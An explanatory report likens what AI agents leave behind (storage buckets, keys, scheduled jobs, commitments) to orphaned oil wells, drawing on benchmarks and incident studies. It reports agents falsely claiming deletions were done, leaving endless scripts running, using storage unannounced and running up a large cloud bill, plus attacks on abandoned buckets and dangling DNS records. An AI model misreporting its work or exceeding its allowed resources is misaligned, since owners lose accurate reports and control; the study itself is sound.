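# Responsibility for what AI agents leave behind: lessons from orphaned wells and abandoned sites

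## What AI agents leave behind, and what an orphaned well is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, so that it can take many steps toward a goal. As it works, it rents storage, generates passwords, starts programs and writes to people, and some of what it creates outlasts the task. If the company behind the agent forgets these leftovers or goes out of business, they stay active with nobody monitoring them.

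The oil and gas industry has had a similar problem since the nineteenth century. An orphaned well is an unsealed well that no longer produces and whose owner has vanished or cannot pay to seal it. American states have tried to deal with these wells through cleanup duties, bonds and public funds. Their record is worth studying before anyone writes similar rules for agents.

### Residual state

A long-horizon task takes an agent many dependent steps, often over hours or days. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can manage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in time a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities that matter for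 AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks have more intermediate steps, which produce most leftovers.

Residual state is anything an agent created or changed that persists after the task ends, other than the result the user asked for. For example, a small firm wants to move its customer database to a new cloud host (the service on which an agent creates things), and an employee gives the task to an agent. The agent copies the data into a storage bucket, which is a rented folder on the host's machines. It creates an access key so that programs can read the bucket, and schedules a nightly job to copy new records so that none are lost during the move. It also emails a software supplier and promises a 12-month order in return for a discount. The new database works and the agent reports success, but eight months later the firm is insolvent.

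The result here is the working database. The bucket, the key, the nightly job and the promise are residual state, although each made sense when the agent created it. The distinction depends only on the request. If the employee had asked for the move "and a nightly backup", the same job and bucket would be part of the result. People often don't specify such details, so classifying what an agent leaves behind sometimes takes guesswork.

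*InfraBench* (2026), a set of 12 tasks in which agents repair computer infrastructure, separately checks whether the repair works and whether the agent cleaned up. The agents did worst on the obligations that remained once the repair worked.

Residual state comes in four kinds.

Stored resources, such as the bucket, rented machines and newly registered accounts, sit on a host and take up space or cost money. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that one successful request can give an agent a hosted service, a computing environment or an account, any of which it can use for later actions.

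Credentials are keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder use a system, like the access key in the example. How much a leftover credential matters depends on what it gives access to, which can be hard to tell from the request that produced it. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, the same permitted request for a cloud machine can return a machine allowed to read only the data for its task, or one that carries a much broader identity. This report also counts loosened permissions as credentials, because they work like spare keys.

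Running or scheduled processes are programs that act without anyone starting them again, like the nightly job. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent named Ash, given a task that should have been short, started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the scripts would be "Hard to manage/kill later", but left the two existing scripts running.

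Commitments are promises, orders, subscriptions or contracts that an agent made in someone's name, like the one in the email to the supplier. Unlike the other things agents leave behind, they exist mainly outside any computer. The supplier still expects twelve months of orders even if the email is deleted.

### Why nothing seems wrong at first

All four are latent hazards, meaning that nothing fails when the task ends and harm occurs only after a later event. The bucket does no damage until a stranger finds it or someone changes its settings, and the key does none until someone steals it. The nightly job is harmless until, for example, a customer asks the firm to erase her records and the firm deletes them from the main database without knowing that the bucket holds a copy. The promise costs the firm nothing until the supplier sends an invoice.

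This makes residual state easy to miss, because people usually check an agent's work when it reports success. It also defeats safeguards that look only at what the agent is doing now. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes the standard design, in which the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. The reset discards what the agent learned but does not affect the bucket. When a stored record or a forgotten permission causes trouble weeks later, they argue, filtering the current request cannot help, because the cause is already in what persisted. The survey also found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than on how to govern it or give it up.

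### The life of a well

An oil or gas well starts out as an asset to the company that drills it, but its output declines over time. As many as 800,000 American wells are now marginal, meaning they yield fewer than 15 barrels of oil equivalent a day, according to the National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). At the end of a well's productive life, states typically require the owner to plug it (seal it permanently, usually with cement) and restore the land around it.

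Plugging a well brings in no revenue, so owners have a reason to put it off. An unplugged well that has stopped producing is called idle as long as it still has an operator. Texas alone had 156,664 shut-in or inactive wells in March 2026, according to a state report cited by IEEFA, an institute that studies energy finance.

The owner then sells the well. An old well that still produces a little is worth more to a small company with low overheads than to a large one, and the buyer takes on the duty to plug it. A speaker in Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* describes wells passing through three or four sales to "some little, small guy who doesn't have the money to plug wells". Then prices fall and the last owner goes bankrupt. The National Wildlife Federation's *A Growing Risk on Public Lands* lists bankruptcy as a common way abandoned wells become orphaned,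 and attributes this to the industry's booms and busts.

Under the federal definition, given in the Interior Department's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025), an orphaned well is one that serves no authorized purpose and whose operator either cannot be found or is unable to plug it and restore the site. A company that still exists and has a known address can therefore have orphaned wells. The definition that the National Academies use also requires a regulator to have made a decision about who is responsible, so there is a period after the owner has failed when the well is not yet listed as orphaned.

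After that, the job usually falls to the state. The National Academies cite estimates of the median plugging cost that range from $20,000 to $76,000, though some deep and complicated wells cost more than $1 million. A bond the operator posted earlier may cover part of the bill.

This sequence fits modern wells better than old ones. Most orphaned wells predate modern regulation, and many were never properly documented. In the industry's early years, drillers rarely plugged wells, and when they did, they used tree stumps, logs, mud or whatever else was at hand.

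The database example follows the modern sequence, except that there is no sale. For eight months the bucket is like an idle well. The firm has forgotten it but still exists and could delete it in a minute. When the firm becomes insolvent, the bucket itself doesn't change, but it becomes orphaned in the sense that applies to both wells and software. It still exists, and no known, solvent party is tracking it or answering for it.

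### Why an unplugged well is dangerous

A well connects layers of rock that used to be separate. Without a sound plug, it can let gas, oil and salty water move between layers, into groundwater or up to the surface. Gas that collects in a basement can explode. This is rare, but the National Academies describe a 2021 explosion in Wheatley, Ontario, that was caused by gas from nearby wells, injured 20 people and led to the demolition of several buildings. Other harms are slower. Their report cites research that found benzene above federal limits at about 70% of the unplugged abandoned wells examined in Pennsylvania. It also cites a review of groundwater contamination from oil and gas in Texas and Ohio that tied around 18% of cases to orphaned wells.

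Plugged wells emit far less methane than unplugged ones. Pring, Barr and Oommen (2025), in *2023 Abandoned Well Emission Estimates for VOC and HAP*, a draft memorandum for the Environmental Protection Agency, use an average of about 10 grams of methane an hour for an unplugged well outside Appalachia and 0.002 grams for a plugged one. In Appalachia, where wells are older, the averages are about 31 and 0.36 grams an hour.

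Some wells leak from the start, but many are latent hazards, like the access key. They can begin to leak when steel corrodes, old barriers crack, or a company injects wastewater nearby and raises the pressure underground. Leakage between rock layers may never show at the surface, and crews sometimes discover it only when they come to plug the well.

### How many there are

Two kinds of well count are in use, and one is about sixteen times the other. The smaller covers documented orphans, which are wells that a state has found and classed as ownerless. State surveys recorded 92,203 of them in 2020 and 141,959 in 2023. The Interior Department attributes most of that 54% rise to better record-keeping, so it is poor evidence that companies were abandoning wells faster. USGS's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well* describes a separate dataset of 117,672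 wells. These counts differ partly because there is no comprehensive national inventory or standard definition. States estimate that another 250,000 to 740,000 orphaned wells are undocumented because of poor records.

The larger number covers all unplugged abandoned wells, including idle wells that still have an owner. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Methodology for US Well Liability* (2024) relies on a 2021 article by Williams, Regehr and Kang, who estimated about 4.05 million abandoned wells, of which 2.3 million were unplugged. Pring and colleagues give a similar total of 4.1 million for 2023, with around 40% plugged. Not all of these wells are orphans, but future orphans will come from this group.

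A 2021 federal law set aside about $4.7 billion for orphaned wells, and by 2025 its money had paid for plugging a little over 10,500 of them. In some places the number of orphaned wells is still rising. The 2020 survey listed 276 in Colorado, while Jaffe (2026), in *Colorado losing ground in fight*, reports 994, and another 1,200 wells that their operators may soon abandon.

### Who is who, and where the comparison fails

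Five parties come up repeatedly in arguments about who should be responsible for residual state. The developer trains and supplies the model. The deployer runs the agent and gives it access, and the user gives it the task. The host stores or runs what the agent creates. The injured third party either had no involvement or only dealt with the agent in good faith.

| Party | In the database example | Closest match in the well story |
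|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that supplies the model | Maker of the drilling equipment |
| Deployer | The small firm | Operator of the well |
| User | Employee who asked for the move | Manager who ordered the drilling |
| Host | Cloud company, email company | Owner of the land |
| Injured third party | Customers whose data leaks, the supplier | Neighbours with gas or brine in their water |

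The analogy is good for the deployer but weak for the developer, who has more influence over what gets left behind than a rig maker does. A drilling rig goes where the crew points it, while a model chooses many of its own steps, and its training affects whether it cleans up afterwards. State regulators declare wells orphaned and send someone to plug them, but no agency does the equivalent for a storage bucket.

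Cleanup costs also differ. Plugging a well takes a rig, a crew and tens of thousands of dollars. Deleting a storage bucket usually takes one command, and the expense lies in finding it and working out whether it is safe to delete. Nobody is likely to be relying on a dead well, but a bucket with a meaningless name might hold the only copy of something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Deletion figured in 39% of these cases. One agent, trying to fix a missing file, removed the entire set of programs that the user needed to build software. The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize what an agent's actions do to a file system. An order to "clean up everything" could easily cause more harm than the leftovers would have.

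Another difference is that what an agent leaves behind can be copied, while a well stays one well in one place. If the nightly job keeps each night's copy, the bucket holds some 240 versions of the customer data by the time the firm fails. Anyone who has read the access key can also keep a copy of it while the original stays in place. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent may even start child agents that outlive it and pursue goals of their own. A count of what an agent has left behind can therefore be right on the day the task ends and wrong a week later.

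The most hopeful difference is that the host can do more. A landowner with an orphaned well can mostly only work around it, while a cloud company knows which account created the bucket, bills for it, and can switch it off. But a forgotten bucket looks much like one that somebody needs, and one host may not see all four leftovers, since the bucket may be with one company and the email with another. No host can cancel the promise, because the supplier will still expect the order even if the email company deletes the message.

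## How agents lose track of what they create, and the harm that follows

A cloud company can see that a bucket exists and who pays for it, but not what it is for. The agent that created the bucket had that information for a while, but agents tend to lose it during ordinary tasks, even when nothing malfunctions. The small firm's database move shows how this happens.

### How tracking is lost

Agents create most of what they leave behind as a means to an end. An employee who asked for a database won't expect to hear what happened to a storage bucket the agent created along the way.

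Once the agent has created the bucket, the bucket's name is in the host's records and in the agent's context window, the limited text that a language model reads to produce each step. The context window contains the request, the agent's earlier steps and its tools' output, which includes the bucket's name. As long as the name is there, the agent can write to the bucket, read from it or delete it.

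Long tasks outgrow the context window, so the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. Ding and colleagues warn that this can delete the exact identifier, date or handle that a later action needs, even when the summary does well on tests of overall recall. For example, "Copied the customer data to temporary storage" describes the work accurately but leaves out the name of the storage bucket, which is needed to delete it. On shorter tasks, the software keeps the context until the session ends, then discards all of it. Sometimes the agent passes the work to another agent with a description of what remains to be done. That description probably doesn't mention the bucket, because the copying is already finished.

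Some agent software keeps notes to prevent this. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, messaging and scheduling, writes daily logs to files and prompts the agent to save important information before the software condenses its context. This works only if the model judges, while still working, that the bucket's name will matter after the task ends. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work in lasting digital workspaces, lists dependence on short-lived context windows among the structural bottlenecks of current systems.

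Notes can also make the problem worse. Some agents save a procedure that worked and replay it later. A procedure saved from the database move would presumably include creating the bucket but not deleting it, so every later move would add another bucket.

Even an agent that still has the bucket's name in its context may never delete the bucket, because agents often stop at the first visible sign of success. The new database answers queries, the agent reports that the move is complete, and the employee closes the window. The database works equally well whether or not the bucket is still there. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents clean up anyway.

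After that, the host keeps everything running by default, which is sensible for the host because customers mind losing data far more than paying a small monthly charge. But leftovers pile up as a result. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026), a page that Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes for startups, describes surprise bills as one of startups' most common complaints and offers an agent that searches a customer's account for idle and "zombie" resources. Resources would not pile up this way if they expired unless someone renewed them.

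An engineer who forgets a storage bucket's name may still remember creating it, and colleagues can ask about it. Once an agent's context is gone, there may be nobody to ask. Records of wells went missing over decades and through several changes of owner, but an agent can lose the only note of a bucket's purpose in an afternoon, even when the firm that owns the bucket is financially sound.

Tracking breaks at different points for the four kinds of residual state:

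| Residual state | Where tracking usually breaks | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Stored resource | Its name drops out when the software shortens or discards the context | The host stores it and bills for it |
| Credential | The key may survive in a settings file, but without its purpose or an end date | The service accepts it until someone revokes it |
| Running or scheduled process | The agent reports success while the process is still active | The computer or its scheduler keeps running it |
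| Commitment | The agent treats a sent message as a finished step and records no duty | The other party still expects performance |

The firm still has the email to the supplier, and its identifier, in its sent folder, but it has no record that the email created a duty. Ding and colleagues describe a "task ledger", a running list of open tasks, deadlines and obligations, that would hold this information. They find that research on agent memory mostly tests whether the agent recalls a task, and rarely whether it keeps the list correct as circumstances change. They also point out that an agent often cannot literally undo its changes to the outside world, because it doesn't own what it changed.

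### Twenty researchers and six live agents

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, gives the most detailed examples of agents starting things and moving on. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account, and access to a group chat and an unrestricted command line. The agents could also act without a new message from a person, through check-ins every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs.

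In one case, a researcher who did not own the agents tried to draw them into endless loops. The researcher first asked Ash, one of the agents, to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

The second attempt led to Ash's two endless background scripts. The researcher had asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch the same file for signs of going stale, so every check changed the file. Ash had the computer run this loop instead of getting stuck in it, using one script to update the file and another to watch it. It later offered to build a version that would scale better.

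The third attempt ended after about six minutes. Another agent, Flux, had mistaken its own chat messages for a twin's and sorted out the confusion without help.

For the fourth, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Along the way, the agents began designing a protocol for coordinating agents. That is not much text for nine days, so the waste was probably minor. The scheduled job that Flux created to check for new messages from Ash is more worrying, because it had no end date and could have kept running after the conversation stopped.

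Storage use grew in a similar way. When a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember their conversations, each kept a file that got longer with every exchange. The researcher then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, which disabled the email server. The agents used this storage without telling their owner.

In other cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. A researcher emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it tried to reset its email account, then announced that the reset was complete. It had wiped only its local email setup, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

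This is a particularly bad way to clean up, because Ash removed its own access to the message but left the message in place. The owner could still log in and delete the message. If an agent made the same mistake with a storage bucket that only it knew about, nobody would have a practical way to find the bucket.

On another occasion, a researcher demanded that Ash erase the names of people it had written about. Ash removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone, although the names were still in the context of its current session. False reports like this do extra damage because people and other agents act on them, and an owner who reads that a deletion is complete has no reason to check.

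*Agents of Chaos* is exploratory and gives no failure rates. Its stated aim was to show that such failures exist in realistic conditions, which takes only one example. The researchers were provoking the agents, so the loops are weak evidence about ordinary office use. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless told to, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead, so leftovers of this type may be less common than the examples suggest. But OpenClaw's scheduler was buggy during the trial and scheduled tasks often failed to run, which would have made forgotten jobs seem less harmful than they would be on a working system. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may behave differently.

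### What research on credentials leaves out

Someone issues a credential, such as a key, for a purpose, an agent uses it, and when the purpose ends, someone should revoke it. Ding and colleagues found that research on long-lived agents mostly ignores what happens to credentials after an agent has used them. It usually treats credentials as configuration that a person sets up before the agent starts work, rather than as something that changes and needs managing.

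The survey found ways to grant and check permission, but very few to revoke it as circumstances change. It found almost no work on retiring a key once the permission behind it has lapsed, tracing which credential allowed which outside effect, or undoing what an agent did with a key after its authority ended. Only 72 of the 435 works dealt with authority, and 27 offered a way to reverse an agent's changes.

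In the database example, any sensible person would say the agent's permission ended with the move. But nothing links the access key to the move, so the key keeps working.

Restarting an agent can add duplicates to what it leaves behind. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored from a saved checkpoint writes its requests again in slightly different words, so the outside service treats them as new. The agent can then make the same payment twice or reuse an approval it had already used up. Presumably it could also create a second storage bucket this way and have only that one in its current context.

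Ding and colleagues describe their survey as a scoped map of the field, not a complete census. It covers research on agents, but security teams have long had ways to limit and replace keys. The survey is therefore good evidence of a gap in agent research, and much weaker evidence about how companies manage their keys in practice.

### The $6,531.30 scan

In May 2026 an agent ran up a large cloud bill while trying to map DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, with chat logs that include remarks by the agent's operator. On May 9 the agent posted a request for an administrator to register it so it could index the network. It set a deadline of the following week, when the AWS key from its operator would expire.

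InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus equipment to spread the load between them. It then repeatedly reapplied the template that described this setup, which created duplicates of everything. Most machines on DN42 are small, and participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the scan. The operator found out about a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894, so "bankrupted" is probably an exaggeration.

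This is mainly a case of unchecked creation rather than of an agent forgetting its servers. The agent was still running, the servers were there for its current task, and the operator discovered them within about a day. The duplicates come closer to residual state, since the scan had no use for them.

The case shows how little time there is to notice a mistake. AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and budget alerts rely on that data, so they can arrive after the money is spent. AWS also logs each new server within minutes of its start, but the operator evidently wasn't watching the log.

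The expiring key would not have solved the problem either. When a key expires, the agent can't make new requests, but servers it has already started keep running and costing money. If the operator had missed the charge for another week, the agent would have been unable to switch off its own servers.

### What strangers do with abandoned buckets and addresses

The best measurements of how forgotten things cause harm come from computer security. The studies of buckets and web addresses below do not involve AI agents, and most of their data predates the widespread use of agents. They are still useful because a bucket works the same way whether a person or an agent created it.

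The simplest danger is that a stranger finds a forgotten bucket that is open to the public. In an experiment described in APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), researchers at UC San Diego and UCLA set up hundreds of bait buckets on S3, Amazon's storage service. Strangers found the public ones by guessing their exact names, not by following links. Because there is no public list of S3 bucket names, a long random name probably gives decent protection, but the firm's name plus the word "backup" probably doesn't.

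Deleting the bucket removes this danger but can introduce another. Once the owner deletes an S3 bucket, anyone with an Amazon account can register its name. Programs and web pages that still use the name will then fetch their files from the new owner's bucket.

watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in 2025 by a security company, measured how often this could happen. Starting in November 2024, its researchers looked for references to S3 buckets that no longer existed, registered about 150 of the names, and logged who asked for what. The project cost a little over $400. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including some from government and military networks, banks and Fortune 500 companies. The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, images of entire virtual machines and templates for setting up cloud systems. One of the old bucket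 names appeared in a 2012 security advisory on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as the place to download a patch.

watchTowr could have answered any of those requests with malicious software but didn't, so it measured exposure and not damage. It had also gone looking for buckets connected with governments, large companies and popular software projects, and an ordinary forgotten bucket would get far less traffic. AWS has since taken control of the 150 buckets to keep them out of the wrong hands.

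Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* points out that a developer who gives up a bucket that delivered updates can no longer send a fix, and often cannot find out who is running the vulnerable software.

A partial cleanup might well be worse than none. Suppose the agent in the database example deletes the bucket but forgets the nightly job. Every night the job will try to send new customer records to a bucket name that a stranger could register. The agent therefore needs to delete the job before the bucket.

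Web addresses have the same weakness. A record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, connects an address such as shop.example.com to the machine or service behind it. If a company gives up a cloud service but leaves its record in place, the record is "dangling", and whoever obtains that service next can publish under the company's address. According to *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020), companies should delete these records as soon as they release the service, but often overlook them, and the records can then last indefinitely. Short-lived cloud machines make the problem worse, which is a concern because agents create and discard many of them.

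Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, looked for real attacks of this kind. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million web addresses, mostly belonging to companies, governments and universities, that pointed to cloud services. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. They regularly copied the pages and searched for suspicious changes, such as thousands of new pages suddenly appearing behind a maintenance notice.

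They found 20,904 hijacked addresses. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, and one organization had more than 100 addresses hijacked. In 75% of cases, the attackers used the address's good reputation to push their own pages up search results, which is mostly a nuisance. But some attackers stole cookies (the small files that keep people logged in), obtained fraudulent security certificates or spread malware.

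Perhaps the most useful finding is that attackers went for services where they could simply type in the abandoned name. Among the real attacks, Frieß and colleagues found no takeovers of unused numerical addresses in the cloud, although security researchers had worried about these and an earlier study had counted more than 700,000 web addresses that pointed to them. Cloud companies hand out numerical addresses more or less at random from a large pool, so getting a particular one takes time and money. The number of leftovers is therefore a much poorer guide to harm than whether a stranger can easily claim one and whether anyone still trusts it.

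The comparison with wells is weak here because a corroded well leaks on its own, while an abandoned bucket or address usually does harm only when someone exploits it. Most forgotten buckets may never hurt anyone. But attackers can search for the valuable ones automatically and from anywhere, so obscurity won't reliably protect a leftover worth stealing.

### Keys that go on working

A thief with a working key has even less to do, because they don't need to guess or register a name. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) studied how people connect AI agents to other software. They work with Okta, which sells login and access systems, so they have a commercial interest in the findings. They looked at plugins that connect outside security products to Microsoft's Copilot. Three quarters could use API keys, which are fixed codes that a program sends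 with each request. Another 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported a method that issues short-lived tokens.

Administrators can often set an API key to expire, but if nobody does, it can keep working for years. Winterford and colleagues write that stolen keys typically stay valid for long periods, which makes them easy to resell, but give no figures. They also found that popular coding tools kept their settings in files that any user of the same computer could read, and people often store keys in those settings as plain text. They cite a scan by the security company GitGuardian, which found at least one exposed secret in 5.2% of projects for connecting agents to other services.

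In many systems, deleting a person's account also deletes the keys they created, and anything that depends on those keys stops working. An administrator who has seen this happen may well leave the next old account alone, which is one way an agent can stay connected after its owner has left.

The study counts only keys that people created for AI agents to use. Any keys that agents create for themselves would be additional.

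Thieves can also make money from stolen keys faster than before. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 for a single day. The team had experimented with a chatbot using access keys it already had. Attackers took the keys from one of its servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's AI service. The keys were a poor choice because they gave access to every model on offer, while the chatbot needed only a small, cheap one. No autonomous agent ran up the bill. In the past, someone who stole a cloud key to mine cryptocurrency had to set up servers, avoid detection and wait for the coins to accumulate, whereas access to a powerful AI model can be resold immediately.

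None of these methods would find a forgotten commitment. Researchers can register an old bucket name and count the requests it receives, or watch a web address for signs of a hijack, but they can't search other people's sent email for promises. Someone in the supplier's accounts department will probably be the first to discover the firm's 12-month order.

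## Testing and training agents to clean up

The most direct evidence on whether agents clean up comes from *InfraBench*, whose October 2026 version covers 18 configurations, each a model plus the coding program that runs it, such as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Each configuration attempted all 12 tasks three times, with full administrator rights and usually a 30-minute limit. The researchers then froze the machines and ran checks not mentioned in the agents' instructions.

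| Type of check | What it tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the repair works now | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | Whether the repair survives a restart | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | Whether stale settings, deployment residue or an open incident remain | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

All 486 cleanup checks come from two tasks, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often agents clean up in general. One of the tasks, Pelican, recreates a real incident at a university computing center. A rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry, so users could not fetch data. The agent had to restore the match and close the incident, but the marker for an open incident was gone in only 1 of 54 checks.

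In the other task, Slurm/Puppet, the agent had to correct settings that had drifted in a cluster's job scheduler. Agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks on this task, or 44%. Slurm/Puppet has eight cleanup checks per attempt and Pelican has one, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Slurm/Puppet. If the two tasks counted equally, the rate would be about 23%.

The checks are also an imperfect test for residual state, because the incident marker and some of the drifted settings seem to have been there before the agent arrived. An agent that missed them failed to finish cleaning up someone else's problem. Such an agent will probably overlook its own storage bucket too, but that is a guess.

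How to interpret these failures depends on whether anyone had told the agents to do this work. *InfraBench* hides its grading rules from the agents, and the paper and its appendices don't print the instructions that the agents see. The task list describes Pelican as "Reconcile federation identity and close incident state", which suggests that the agents knew about the incident. The entry for Slurm/Puppet mentions only configuration drift. The *InfraBench* team has published the instructions for some tasks, but its July 2026 release includes neither of these two. If the Pelican instruction did mention the incident, agents ignored it almost every time. If it didn't, they failed to guess an operator's custom, which is a much easier problem to fix.

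Every configuration missed some cleanup, even with Fable 5, which scored highest. Average scores across the 12 tasks ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Only one attempt, by Grok 4.5, closed the Pelican incident completely, and that model failed to do so on its other two tries. The tests included no OpenAI models, and newer Claude models have come out since.

### Looking for side effects directly

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) comes closer to testing for leftovers. It consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent completed 20.6% of them. On a subset of the tasks, the researchers ran eight checks for severe side effects. The checks are separate from the task score, so an agent can complete a task and still fail a check.

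| What the checks look for | Kind of residual state |
|---|---|
| Excessive disk use or large temporary files | Stored resource |
| Unexpected programs still running in the background | Running process |
| Users added to powerful groups, changed administrator settings, or screen access left open | Credential (loosened permission) |
| Exposed secrets, damaged documents, or a bypassed sandbox | Mostly harm done during the task |
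| No check | Commitment |

Most of these checks need little knowledge of the task, so other benchmarks could easily adopt them. But none of the eight checks tests whether an agent made a commitment it shouldn't have, even though agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* send messages and submit forms.

The researchers illustrate the checks with cases and don't give pass rates. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left, but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and used up the disk. Another published a project that still contained an access key.

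They also reviewed all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third. Opus 4.7 made system-level changes in 35 of its 108 tasks, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. These counts don't exclude changes the agents later reversed, so they don't measure residual state.

### When to take the score

Most evaluations score the state of the world when the agent stops. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) show in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that this can give the wrong result. They replayed a fixed list of tool calls, without any model, against a small service that acknowledged each write at once but could apply it later. The delay was 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each setting. Scoring as soon as the calls stopped recorded 50 successes out of 200, while waiting for the pending writes to finish recorded 200.

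The researchers then tested whether one run could affect the next. Run A scheduled a write, and run B started with a fresh copy of its task but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, A's late write replaced the value that B's score depended on. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for A's write to finish, then restored the service and checked it before starting B.

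Casheekar and Tangirala constructed these conditions. Three of the four delays were above zero, and every delayed write landed too late, so three quarters of the trials had to go wrong. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

Their review of ten public benchmarks is a little more informative about real practice. Eight had clear documentation of how they reset or deliberately keep the environment between runs. Only two documented what happens to operations still in progress at scoring time, and only in part. Six didn't mention it, and the question didn't apply to the other two. Only one person classified the benchmarks, and some may have undocumented safeguards. But Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report of real test runs in which an agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used.

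Delayed scoring would help reveal some residual state. If the evaluator waits a simulated day, the nightly job from the database move will run again and can be detected. The bucket and the access key would look the same even after a month, so to catch them the evaluator has to list what exists before and after the task, or simulate the event that makes them harmful. For example, a simulated customer could ask the firm to erase her records, and the evaluator could then search for surviving copies.

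Sandboxes also hide leftovers. *Planarian* (2026) describes how the software that runs an agent often starts a container (an isolated environment on the computer) for a task and removes it when the task ends. This removes any files and programs inside the container, but not anything the agent created on an outside service. Removing the container is a good way to clean up a user's computer, but in training it means that an agent can leave a mess in every container without consequence, and it may then do the same in a real cloud account.

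### Why training gives agents little reason to clean up

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the requested result, cleaning up doesn't raise it, and can lower it if the developer also penalizes long attempts.

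*MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, uses a simple reward of this type. The agent gains 10 points for success, loses 10 for failure, and gets 0 for an unclear outcome. It loses half a point for an invalid action. A length penalty starts at half the maximum length and rises steadily to 1 point at the maximum. No part of the reward depends on what the agent leaves behind, which is reasonable for a game but less so for work on a company's servers.

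Suppose a developer used this reward to train an agent on the database move, with a maximum length of 10,000 tokens. Moving the database takes 6,000 tokens, and cleaning up takes another 1,500. When cleaning up, the agent also has a 2% chance of deleting something the new database needs and so failing the task.

| Attempt | Expected task reward | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the database and stop | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
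| Move the database and clean up | 9.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 |

Training would favor the agent that stops. The difference is small, but training applies it over and over.

Some length penalties could make this worse. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one that compares attempts at the same task. When enough attempts succeed, the penalty sets a reference length based on the successful ones and takes reward away from successes that run well past it. If most successful attempts skip cleanup, one that cleans up can lose reward for its extra length. The developers found that the penalty improved generalization and stopped responses from growing too quickly. But it applies when an agent is already fairly good at a task, which is when a developer would most want it to learn to clean up.

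The owner of a dry well has a similar incentive to skip plugging it, but a state can only impose penalties and require deposits. An AI developer, unlike an oil regulator, can change what the agent learns to pursue.

### Penalties for side effects

The standard proposal is to subtract something from the reward for what the agent changed:

total reward = task reward − λ × distance between the final state and a baseline state

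The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, such as the state before the task began. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a given change.

In the database example, suppose each leftover adds 1 to the distance. An agent that stops without cleaning up leaves the bucket, the key, the nightly job and the promise to the supplier, so it scores 9.8 − 4λ. An agent that cleans up removes everything except the promise, which it can't take back, and scores 9.1 − λ. Cleaning up scores higher than stopping if λ is above about 0.23. Declining the task scores 0, so λ must also be below 9.1 for cleaning up to score higher than declining.

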